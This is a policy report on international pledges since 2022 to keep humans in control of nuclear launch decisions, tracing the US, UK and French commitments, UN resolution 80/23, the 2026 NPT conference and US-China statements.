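# Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions: the pledges made since 2022 and the case for binding ones

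## The 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn a government of attack, advise its leaders, and transmit and carry out orders to use nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which its parties review at periodic conferences, recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Since 2022 several of the nine have declared that humans, not artificial intelligence (AI), will decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Rival powers have come closer to agreeing on this than on any other restraint on military AI, and advocates of wider rules often propose it as the place to start.

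The United States, Britain and France made the first of these pledges in three documents published between June and October 2022. Theirs was a declaratory commitment, a public statement of policy that creates no legal duty and that a government can withdraw at will. How much they promised depends on which steps in a decision to use nuclear weapons the commitment covers, because a machine can be involved in any of them.

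### The steps of a nuclear decision

The American sequence is the best known. Satellites detect a launch by the heat of the rocket engines, and ground radars track whatever is in flight (detection). Officers at warning centres judge whether the signals amount to an attack, how large it is and where it is heading (assessment). Senior commanders brief the president and set out possible responses, mostly from plans their staffs prepared long before (advice and options). The president then decides, and needs nobody's consent. Officers use codes to confirm that the order comes from the president (authentication), and the crews of missile silos, submarines and bombers carry it out (execution). An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, so under attack all the steps up to the order may have to be completed in less time than that. A government considering using nuclear weapons first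 would go through much the same steps under less time pressure.

Early warning has long relied heavily on machines. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the American system as already semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the data. AI is now entering this stage too. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that estimates from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile, so that operators have fewer false tracks to deal with. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for tools that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and show connections that analysts might miss. Agahi also lists uses that researchers have proposed, such as comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch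 with those of known missiles and detecting a faulty sensor from its odd readings. The last use matters because technical failures caused several past false alarms. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, counts more than 200 components in American NC3. It says the early-warning sensors now use simpler forms of AI and expects that decision-support tools may follow.

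The officers in charge have been fairly open about wanting more AI. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, told a conference in Omaha that NC3 had to become more resilient and that AI was part of the answer (Breaking Defense, 2024). In the same speech, he said AI would "enhance our decision-making capabilities", "but we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, 2024). Cotton also asked for research into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes", an issue that matters for the pledge. A month later, he told an audience in Washington that the command did not have, and never would have, an equivalent of the computer that controls the American arsenal in the film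 *WarGames* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *STRATCOM Boss*, 2024).

By March 2026 the command was already using AI routinely. Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, told a House subcommittee that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", where they help to analyse and interpret large streams of data. Kimball (2026) quotes the statement in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* as evidence of how fast AI is being integrated. It is unclear from the quoted sentence which steps involve these tools, and the command's mission includes much besides warning of attack. But analysing data streams belongs to the steps before the president's decision, and neither commander suggested using AI in the steps after it.

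A system with a human *in the loop* cannot act until a person authorises the action, while one with a human *on the loop* acts by itself unless a person stops it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from a Washington research and advocacy group, takes its definition of the first phrase from a 2012 Pentagon text about weapons that select and engage targets. That definition suits a launch order better than early warning, because no one authorises a satellite to process each image. In practice, the phrase has had a looser meaning in nuclear command, which the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* describes as people checking and analysing the information that the systems supply, dealing with technical faults as they arise, and making the launch decision. A state can therefore require a person to authorise a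 launch and still let software discard a radar track without human review.

A person in the loop is a safeguard only if that person thinks independently of the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement, especially under time pressure. In the best-known nuclear case, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, resisted it. He was on duty at the command centre of the Soviet satellite warning system near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983 when the system signalled one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and he doubted a system that had only recently entered service. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

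Petrov's job was to assess alarms, and he had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported this one as genuine, people would still have made the launch decision, and they might well have noticed the error. But they would have made that decision within minutes, based on a false report.

### The three texts of 2022

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on the technology, proposed a public pledge in 2021, before any government had made one. According to the Arms Control Association, it recommended that the United States and other key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons".

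Britain acted first, publishing its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 15 June 2022. The document is long and mostly about data, procurement and skills, with a short passage on deterrence. The strategy says that AI might encourage escalation at machine speed, or might lead to better-informed decisions and so reduce the risk of miscalculation. It promises that "human political control of our nuclear weapons" will continue at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and urges other nuclear states to promise something similar. This wording allows Britain to use AI in its nuclear systems as long as political control continues. In a draft national report for the NPT in 2025, the UK Government explained that only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of British weapons and that this ensures political control. On that account, the British promise covers only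 one step, the leader's decision.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States went further in their joint working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). They wrote the three-page paper, dated 29 July, for the NPT Review Conference that opened in New York three days later. In it, they undertook to "maintain human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" what they called sovereign decisions on the employment of nuclear weapons. Diplomats have since copied, shortened and argued over this sentence, which this report calls the 2022 wording.

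The pledge is one sentence, the seventh of nine items in a list of ways to reduce nuclear risk, between a promise to keep weapons secure and an offer of better crisis hotlines. It opens with the words "consistent with long-standing policy", and neither it nor the rest of the paper mentions AI. The three governments were much more concerned with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and they began the paper by condemning Moscow's "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric". The sentence came to be read as a pledge about AI because of what officials said afterwards. In *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction* (Bell, 2024), Alexandra Bell, a senior State Department official for nuclear affairs, said the three governments had drawn a "clear red line with respect to the use of AI and automation".

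The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, included an American version of the pledge in October 2022. The United States would "in all cases" keep a human "in the loop" for the same critical actions, here tied to the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment", so the American text covers stopping a nuclear war as well as starting one. The pledge comes at the end of a paragraph about accidental and mistaken launch, after assurances that American land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert, that redundant sensors would characterise an attack with high confidence, and that the country can launch while under attack but does not rely on doing so. In that context, the pledge looks like another long-standing safeguard against error.

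### What the wording covers

If the pledge promised only that a human would *decide*, software could still detect a launch, classify it as an attack, rank the possible responses and put the top one in front of the president, as long as the president gave the order. The word "informing" extends human control to detection, assessment and advice, and "executing" extends it to the officers who authenticate the order and the crews who carry it out. The 2021 commission had addressed only authorisation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, describes a growing international consensus that covers only the authorisation and execution of a launch. Of these formulas, only the 2022 wording would require a human in Petrov's role, assessing warnings of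 an attack.

How much the pledge requires depends on the word "critical", which the drafters left undefined. It could mean any action the leader could not decide without, which would cover the final assessment and the briefing, and perhaps little else. It could also mean any action in which a mistake could change the decision, which would cover nearly everything that feeds into it, down to the software in the sensors. Contractors are now building systems that the pledge would cover under the second reading but not the first.

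The three governments probably understand the pledge to permit AI-filtered warning data, provided that a person assesses the filtered data before it reaches the leader. Under the broad reading, the United States would break the pledge if a program that sorts missile tracks from false ones dropped a track before any operator saw it, because a machine would have performed a critical act of informing with no human control. The governments very probably do not read it that way. They described the pledge as consistent with existing policy, and existing practice already included semi-automated detection. Bell, in the same speech that called the pledge a red line, welcomed AI that could supply "high-quality information to decision makers". A clear breach would take something cruder, such as a system that sent its own finding of an attack to the president with no officer in between.

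This is a sensible place for a government to draw the line, but much of the danger lies in uses that are still permitted. An officer can question an alarm on the screen, as Petrov did, but not a track that the software never displayed. When the software does display something and estimates with confidence that it is a missile, automation bias makes the officer less likely to doubt it, and that doubt is supposed to be the safeguard. For reasons like these, Kimball calls the human in the loop necessary but "clearly insufficient". He also worries that a president with little time might be given a list of countermoves composed by an algorithm. The 2022 wording does bear on such a list, since offering options is surely part of informing a decision, but it is unclear whether it would forbid the list or only require a staff officer to review it first.

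The joint paper separately promises procedures that allow leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". Cotton argued for AI partly on the grounds that it would give leaders more time, or what the general called more "decision space". Kimball expects AI to speed up the process and weaken human oversight. Both could be right about different systems. The pledge sets no minimum time, or any other threshold, for a person's involvement to count as control.

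AI can also inform a nuclear decision without being added to the nuclear command system, a problem that Cotton called indirect integration. For example, an intelligence tool built for conventional war might report that an adversary is dispersing its mobile missile launchers, and an analyst might put that finding into a briefing that reaches the president. Shanahan, quoted by Kimball, has warned that using AI to fuse many sources into one picture "may create false confidence in the information that is shaping leaders' situational awareness". Under the broad reading of "critical", the three governments would have to trace such inputs through their whole intelligence apparatus. Nothing in the 2022 texts suggests that they took on that task.

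Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, read the joint paper a little more generously. They take its two promises, on human control and on time for leaders, to imply some self-restraint in adopting AI and some backup measures against accidental use. They also want governments to work out what level and degree of human control is required, which implies that nobody had done so by 2022.

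### Why restraint began here

Governments have agreed to very little on most military uses of AI. Nuclear launch was easier for several reasons, the plainest being that no one had to change anything. In all three countries, the authority to use nuclear weapons already belonged to an elected leader. Leaders have an obvious interest in keeping that authority, and the commanders below them show no wish to see it pass to a machine. With autonomous weapons on the battlefield, by contrast, taking the human out can make a drone faster or let it work when its radio link fails, so a promise to keep the human in would mean giving up a combat advantage.

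The joint paper needed agreement from only three of the nine nuclear-armed states, and those three are allies. They also had reason to bring a list of responsible practices to the NPT review in New York. Most parties to the treaty have no nuclear weapons, and at every review they complain that the parties with nuclear weapons are slow to disarm. The list was especially useful in 2022 because the three governments wanted to set themselves apart from Russia.

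The severity of a possible error also helped make agreement possible. Governments can agree that a machine must not start a nuclear war without agreeing on how reliable the machine is, because even a very low failure rate would be too high and there would be no chance to correct a mistake. A government that is enthusiastic about AI can take this position as readily as one that fears it.

Finally, the promise seemed easy to make. In the Omaha speech, Cotton presented the human in the loop as a condition for adopting AI widely rather than as a limit on its use. The promise was easy partly because of these three states' military position. Automating the launch itself makes military sense only for retaliation after a strike has killed the leadership or cut it off. A state that trusts its forces to survive a first strike has less need for such automation, and the U.S. Department of Defense says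 the posture of American forces allows them to withstand an initial attack. Britain and France keep missile submarines at sea for the same purpose. A state with fewer or more exposed weapons might find the same promise harder to make.

### Restating old policy, and the reports of 2026

An obvious objection is that the pledge restrained nobody, because human control was already the policy, as the three governments said in the same sentence that promised it. So far as the public record shows, no programme stopped because of the pledge, and AI went on entering NC3 after 2022 much as it would have anyway. Outsiders also cannot check compliance. UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes* reports that when a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in British nuclear command, the minister repeated that only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of nuclear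 weapons and declined to add anything, because governments do not discuss such matters in detail.

A published promise is harder to abandon than an unwritten practice, which can lapse without anyone outside the government noticing. Once a government has stated the practice to the other parties to a treaty, rivals and allies can see whether it later repeats, changes or drops the statement. Officials can also cite the text against a proposal inside their own ministry. Bell similarly argued that joint statements have "significant value" because they give assurance about how states will adopt these technologies. This argument seems right about what governments declare, but it applies much less to what they build. For example, a government could change how its warning software filters data without changing any published statement.

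At the 2026 NPT Review Conference, the United States said it had released a national report and held a voluntary side event to discuss it. The Trump administration, then in office, was speeding up the military's adoption of autonomous weapons and AI while diplomacy on the subject stalled, according to Kimball, but it kept the nuclear pledge. In the report, which the Arms Control Association quotes, the administration promised that a human would stay in the loop "in all cases", both for "informing" and for "executing" presidential decisions to begin or end nuclear use.

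The American sentence nearly repeats that of 2022 but omits the phrase "all actions critical to". This could widen the pledge, since human involvement in informing the president no longer depends on the troublesome qualifier "critical". It could equally loosen the pledge, because the promise no longer attaches to each action, and a single officer somewhere in the chain might satisfy it. Or someone may only have been shortening the sentence. Anyone can compare the two versions, and defenders of declaratory commitments say that is the purpose of such texts. It is harder to find any consequence of changing the wording. The Arms Control Association, which follows this language as closely as anyone, presents the American sentence as a reaffirmation and does not mention the missing words. France took the safer course of referring back to the 2022 commitment in its own national report for the conference,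 under a heading on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them.

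## Attempts to extend the pledge to other states, 2023 to 2026

On 16 February 2023, less than four months after publishing its Nuclear Posture Review, the United States asked every other state to make the same promise. The State Department presented a Political Declaration on military AI in The Hague, at the first intergovernmental summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Later summits were held in Seoul (2024) and A Coruña (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the declaration's twelve non-binding provisions. Most cover the ordinary acquisition and use of military software, such as legal reviews, testing and operator training. One repeats the wording that three allies used in 2022 to describe their own practice, but introduces it with "States should", so it applies to all states, including the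 great majority that have no nuclear weapons.

The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quotes a State Department spokesman, Vedant Patel, who said the aim was to begin "building international consensus around responsible behavior". At the end of October 2023, the United States had still not announced any endorsing states, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published by the American Society of International Law. The revised US text, which AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, dates to 9 November, no longer contained the nuclear provision.

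### What changed between February and November 2023

The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, from November, has ten measures, while the February version had twelve provisions. A promise to keep talking moved to a separate list of undertakings for endorsing states, so only the nuclear provision disappeared. The November text also loosens some of the language about people. It still calls for personnel to exercise appropriate care, but drops the phrase "including appropriate levels of human judgment". The ability to switch off a misbehaving system became an example of a suitable safeguard rather than a design requirement. But the November text adds that states should train users against automation bias. These changes are weak evidence that the drafters had stopped caring about human control.

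Governments that endorse the declaration promise nothing about nuclear weapons. The final text gives no reason for omitting the nuclear provision, so the reason can only be inferred. The February version referred to "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment", which treats the use of such weapons as something a government may legitimately decide on. Many governments reject that idea, and those without nuclear weapons may have been unwilling to endorse it. But about 60 states accepted nearly the same sentence in Seoul ten months after the final text, so the wording cannot have deterred everyone. The provision may instead have been dropped because endorsing states undertake to implement the measures and publish information on how they do so, and most would have had nothing to implement under it. One or more of the nuclear-armed governments that Washington hoped to attract may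 also have objected.

The second REAIM summit, which nearly 100 countries attended in Seoul, repeated the wording in its "Blueprint for Action" on 10 September 2024. The Blueprint is a general document about law, ethics and further discussion, with a sentence on human control and involvement in actions concerning nuclear employment. China attended but did not sign, and its embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond when Agence France-Presse asked for comment. The agency's report, published by Fortune as *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), overstates the document in its title, since the Blueprint is not legally binding and sets no penalty for ignoring it.

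China, which did not endorse the Blueprint, probably objected to something other than the principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It affirmed that principle jointly with the United States two months after Seoul. It had also joined the general "call to action" that 57 governments agreed on in The Hague, so it was willing to sign some REAIM documents. It may have objected to the broad promise about "informing" a decision, or to one of the many parts of the Blueprint that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

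The summits' larger weakness as a way of spreading the pledge was that several nuclear-armed states did not endorse their texts. The hosts did not invite Russia to The Hague or Seoul because of its invasion of Ukraine, and India and Israel did not endorse the 2023 call to action. Most of the governments that endorsed the Seoul text have no nuclear weapons, so its sentence on nuclear weapons concerned other countries' arsenals. Such statements can still create an expectation that nuclear-armed states find awkward to defy, but they do not commit those states to anything.

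### Resolution 80/23

Mexico took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where all nine nuclear-armed states have a vote. It began consultations in July 2025 and that October presented a draft resolution to the First Committee, which handles disarmament. Mexico's delegate told the committee that the draft would cost nothing and set up no new process, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions.

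*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution, is a recommendation, but it "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this control, and to declare that systems containing AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also urges them to tell "relevant forums" what they have done, voluntarily and as far as national security allows. The resolution calls for common understandings and for confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as notifications or published policies, that reduce mistrust and miscalculation. It also puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026.

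The resolution applies to command systems as a whole, without the qualifier "critical" that made the scope of the earlier 2022 pledge so uncertain. It goes further still by using the word "operationalizing". A government that took the word seriously would have to explain how a person exercises control at each stage, including, for example, who reviews the tracks that warning software discards. None of the 2022 texts called for anything close to that.

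If "nuclear-weapon States" has its NPT meaning, the request to publish policies also applies mainly to Russia. In the preamble, the Assembly took note of the joint affirmation by China and the United States and of the long-standing policy of France and Britain, but it recorded no commitment by Russia, the fifth such state. Mexico may not have intended to single Russia out, but a Russian diplomat reading the draft would have noticed the omission. The other four could hardly claim to have shown publicly how they put their commitments into practice either.

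Many supporters without nuclear weapons feared that a demand for human control might be taken as approval of nuclear weapons in human hands, so the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appears in each of the first three operative paragraphs. Zimbabwe's delegate told the committee that the country's vote was not "a license for any use or threat of use", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt, which also voted in favour, regretted that the sponsors had given up much of the draft's original ambition to seek wider support.

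Despite the concessions, no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists nine votes against: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain, the United States, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. Two paragraphs were also voted on separately. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a tally by a disarmament monitoring group, records 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions, for a preambular paragraph on technical failings such as malfunctions and hallucinations. Even the paragraph that put the subject on the next session's agenda drew 8 votes against and 44 abstentions, with 104 in favour.

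### Why the authors of the pledge voted against

France explained the vote on behalf of all three allies on 31 October 2025, after the committee had voted. The statement covers many disarmament resolutions and has only three sentences on this one. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) says that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications, then repeats the 2022 wording, which it calls the three countries' long-standing commitment.

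The three states could vote against a demand for human control without contradicting their own pledge to keep it, because a government can follow a policy and still dislike a resolution about it. They restated the pledge in the same paragraph, which made clear that the vote was not a withdrawal. The vote still looked inconsistent, and Egypt's delegate complained that the nuclear-weapon states had chosen to "turn their back" on a genuine search for agreement.

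Their stated objection also has some basis in the text. The resolution has a paragraph on AI's opportunities, but it covers only disarmament, which AI might help to verify, make more transparent and make harder to reverse. The resolution does not mention that AI might give leaders better warning or, as General Cotton had argued, more time. Other governments noticed the same gap. Australia said the resolution would have benefited from more balance, and Switzerland said it could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

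But Australia and Switzerland voted for the resolution anyway. Japan abstained, citing the balance between risks and opportunities. The complaint about benefits therefore better explains why the three allies did not vote yes than why they voted no instead of abstaining.

They must have had some other reason. The United States may have been motivated partly by a general dislike of UN texts on military AI. That year the Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain, which the United States opposed after supporting a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning that the broader text risked "creating a global governance regime" to centralise control of the technology. This cannot explain the French and British votes, since the two countries were not among the five states that opposed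 the broader resolution or the five that abstained, and objected to the nuclear text in particular.

In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute, Mennesson and Harjani (2026) suggest that the nuclear-armed opponents wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. That seems the most likely explanation for France and Britain. In the same statement, the three allies rejected several other resolutions in which states without nuclear weapons told nuclear-armed states how to behave, and the British minister who refused to go into detail in the House of Lords would have been no more willing to do so in a UN forum. Yet voting yes would have required little of them, since reporting was voluntary and each government could decide for itself what national security allowed it to publish.

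The votes damaged the effort to extend the pledge to other states, though they did not weaken what the three governments promise about their own weapons. In 2023 the United States had told all states that they "should" keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. When 118 states later supported a similar principle in a text drafted by Mexico, the United States voted against it, alongside Russia and North Korea. A reasonable observer could conclude that Washington, London and Paris want other nuclear powers to adopt the pledge, but do not want states without nuclear weapons to write its terms or ask how the three governments are keeping it.

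### The drafts of the 2026 NPT Review Conference

The next attempt needed the agreement of all five nuclear-weapon states, because NPT review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus. The parties met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026. The conference president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated an early draft and revised it four times. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons and to measures against the risks of combining them with new technologies, including interference with command and control. Neither reference remained in the fourth revision, which referred instead to discussing the "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". This was close to the balance France, Britain and the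 United States had asked for the previous autumn.

Viet never put the document forward for adoption, mainly because the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it. AI did not cause the failure, and adoption would not have restored the language on human control, which was no longer in the text. The American delegate said that the United States had been ready to accept the fourth revision. The United States had restated the human-in-the-loop pledge in its national report at the same conference, but it was evidently content for the joint document to leave the subject out.

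The published accounts do not establish that Russia was responsible for the deletion, although its vote in December makes it a plausible candidate. The UN's account does not name the state or states that wanted the reference removed. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) reported from the conference for the magazine Arms Control Today. Their article, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, describes apparent Russian objections in the final round, but to paragraphs on North Korea and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. They also report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments on reducing the number and role of their weapons. The reference to human control was not quite such a commitment, but four of the five had voted against similar language less than six months earlier, and Viet was cutting the draft from thirteen pages to eight. Russia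 may have asked for the deletion, but other states may have wanted it too, and the reference may have had few determined defenders.

### Russia, India, Pakistan and the missing definitions

Russia explained its opposition most fully on 30 October 2025, the day before the committee voted on Mexico's draft. Its delegate said that states should not separate the nuclear uses of AI from strategic stability, and that the discussion belonged primarily among states with nuclear weapons because it involved extremely sensitive matters. The delegate also called the initiative premature, arguing that governments had no shared understanding of what AI is or what human control means, and that any commitment made without one would be speculative and open to varied interpretations. Russia urged other delegations to vote against the draft. In explaining its own vote, it did not say that humans would make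 Russian decisions on nuclear use.

India made a similar point about concepts but drew a milder conclusion. Its delegate said that AI in nuclear command was a very complex subject that needed more deliberation, that it might improve these systems, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. But the delegate also stated India's position that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". This is a declaratory commitment of a sort, but it covers only the decision, not the information that leads to it or the execution that follows.

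Pakistan gave different reasons, according to Mennesson and Harjani. It argued that the resolution dealt with too few of the risks, since AI can also affect nuclear stability outside command systems. It also objected that the text did not account for how much nuclear-armed states differ in how they manage these systems and what they disclose about them. A state with a smaller arsenal may well fear that details of its command arrangements would help an enemy plan to disable them, although Mennesson and Harjani do not report that Pakistan said so. They describe China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states.

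The complaint about definitions had merit. The resolution defines neither AI nor human control, and existing definitions of AI differ widely. The Political Declaration of November 2023 defines AI as the ability of machines to do work that would normally take human intelligence, with the caveat that people interpret the concept in different ways. Mennesson and Harjani, writing about nuclear command, limit the term to systems trained on large datasets and exclude those that follow pre-programmed rules. The Soviet warning system that Petrov doubted in 1983 would arguably be AI under the declaration's definition but almost certainly not under theirs. The meaning of human control is also unclear. Switzerland, which supported the resolution, said that the text did not take into account what is specific to ensuring human control of nuclear weapons and that the follow-up lacked concrete detail.

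Agreed definitions matter more for some steps in the decision than for others. A common rule for warning and advice would need them, because governments would have to know which software the rule covers and how closely an officer must check its output. Russia's argument that the concepts are unsettled is strong here, and it applies to the 2022 wording as much as to Mexico's resolution. A promise that only a person may order the use of nuclear weapons needs no definition of AI, since it excludes every kind of machine. India could make that promise in one sentence while agreeing with Russia about the concepts. China had made it a year earlier in talks between nuclear-armed states, the kind of setting Russia says it prefers.

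## The US–China statement of 2024 and its successors

At an online briefing on 2 May 2024, Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the US State Department, said that Washington had made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control of nuclear weapons, as had Britain and France. *AI must not be allowed to control nuclear weapons* (Rai, 2024) quotes him as adding that the United States "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". Dean also suggested a joint statement by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT.

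China answered within seven months, in a joint statement with the United States. Russia answered alone after two years, in its national report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference. According to an unofficial translation quoted by the Arms Control Association, Russia said that people have "a decisive role" in nuclear matters, under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders.

### From refusal to agreement

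Before the 2024 statement, China had shown little interest in a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command. Newspapers predicted one before Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met near San Francisco in November 2023, but the two presidents agreed only to start government talks on AI. In February 2024, as Rai notes, China proposed a different priority: a treaty in which the largest nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. Such a treaty would not have required China to change its policy, since it has promised no first use since its first nuclear test in 1964. The United States has always refused to make that promise.

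The talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, twelve days after Dean's briefing. The American delegation complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on technology. The two governments issued no joint statement. In July China suspended separate talks on arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, and in September it did not endorse the Seoul text.

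Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The White House reported that they had affirmed the principle of "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and had also discussed the risks of military AI. China's official summary contained the same affirmation. China had never affirmed this before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

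American officials presented the affirmation as one of the main results of the meeting, while the Chinese summary gave more prominence to four "red lines" that Washington must not cross, beginning with Taiwan. In his opening remarks, Xi also attacked American export controls on the advanced chips that AI runs on and the tools for making them.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither country was about to hand control of its weapons to a machine, but that the risk was a long-term one and the statement was a place to start. The timing probably helped, since Biden had two months left in office and Xi could agree to one sentence without having to negotiate its details with the same administration.

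### What the agreed sentence covers

The Lima sentence covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The 2022 wording also covers actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision. Because the Lima sentence omits those words, it does not cover detection, assessment, advice, authentication or the launch itself. China or the United States could let software judge whether an attack was under way, choose a response and pass the order to the missiles without breaking the agreement, as long as a person gave that order.

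A leader might even give the order in advance. Suppose a government built a system to retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed the capital, and its leader switched the system on during a crisis. The government could argue that a human had already made the decision. Most people would probably say this defeats the purpose of the sentence, but its wording doesn't settle the question.

The omission of "informing" matters more for China now than it would have twenty years ago. China traditionally planned to absorb a nuclear strike and retaliate later, which left time to find out what had happened. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a shift towards being able to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land. A leader who has to decide within minutes depends heavily on the warning system, and the Lima sentence does not require a human to check its output.

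The wording very likely had to be narrow for China to agree, since China had not endorsed the broader Seoul text two months earlier. The narrow wording also let the two governments avoid defining AI or describing their warning systems to each other.

### Two readings of the statement

Supporters of the statement can concede that it changed nothing in either arsenal. In their view, it helped that the statement demanded so little. Two rivals that could barely keep their arms control talks going could both agree to it without risk, and doing so gave them a reason to meet again and discuss the harder parts. Sullivan's remarks lend some support to this view, as does the advice of the American commission on AI, which in 2021 recommended both a public pledge and separate talks with Russia and China about the effect of AI on stability in a crisis.

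Sceptics reply that the sentence contains nothing to build on. Like the 2022 pledge, it does not define human control. The two governments announced no working group and no date for further talks on the subject, and neither can check what the other does. With no next step planned, a promise to do what both sides already intended could be forgotten when the presidents changed.

If the Lima statement was a first step, we would expect Chinese and American officials to have gone on to discuss warning systems, advice to leaders, or at least the meaning of human control. If it was empty, we would expect later documents to repeat it loosely or drop it, with no consequences either way.

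For about a year and a half, events favoured the sceptics. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice. That month, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the planned talks would be the two countries' first on any AI topic since Donald Trump returned to office.

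China returned to the general idea in a November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. The Arms Control Association quotes China as calling it essential that people bear "the ultimate responsibility" and keep control of "all relevant weapons systems", so that nothing happens without authorisation. This is broader than the Lima statement because it applies to weapons in general. But it is also looser, because a person can bear ultimate responsibility for an action without having decided on it. An officer is responsible for what subordinates do, and a government could likewise say that an officer is responsible for what a machine does.

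The sentence also does not mention nuclear weapons, though they are presumably among the "relevant" systems. China published it in the same season that it abstained at the UN, so it was willing to state the principle itself but not to vote for a version written by others. The white paper does not prove that the Lima principle survived the change of American president, because it is a statement by one government that China could have written without the Lima meeting.

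### The incident channel of September 2026

After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, China published a list of eight points on which the two presidents had agreed. *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Wang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, lists them, including points on Iran, trade, drugs and the loan of two giant pandas to the zoo in Atlanta. On AI, the presidents agreed to establish a dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. None of the eight points concerns human control of nuclear weapons.

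CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The two militaries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It might matter more in a nuclear crisis than the AI channel, since officers on each side would presumably use it to ask what the other was doing.

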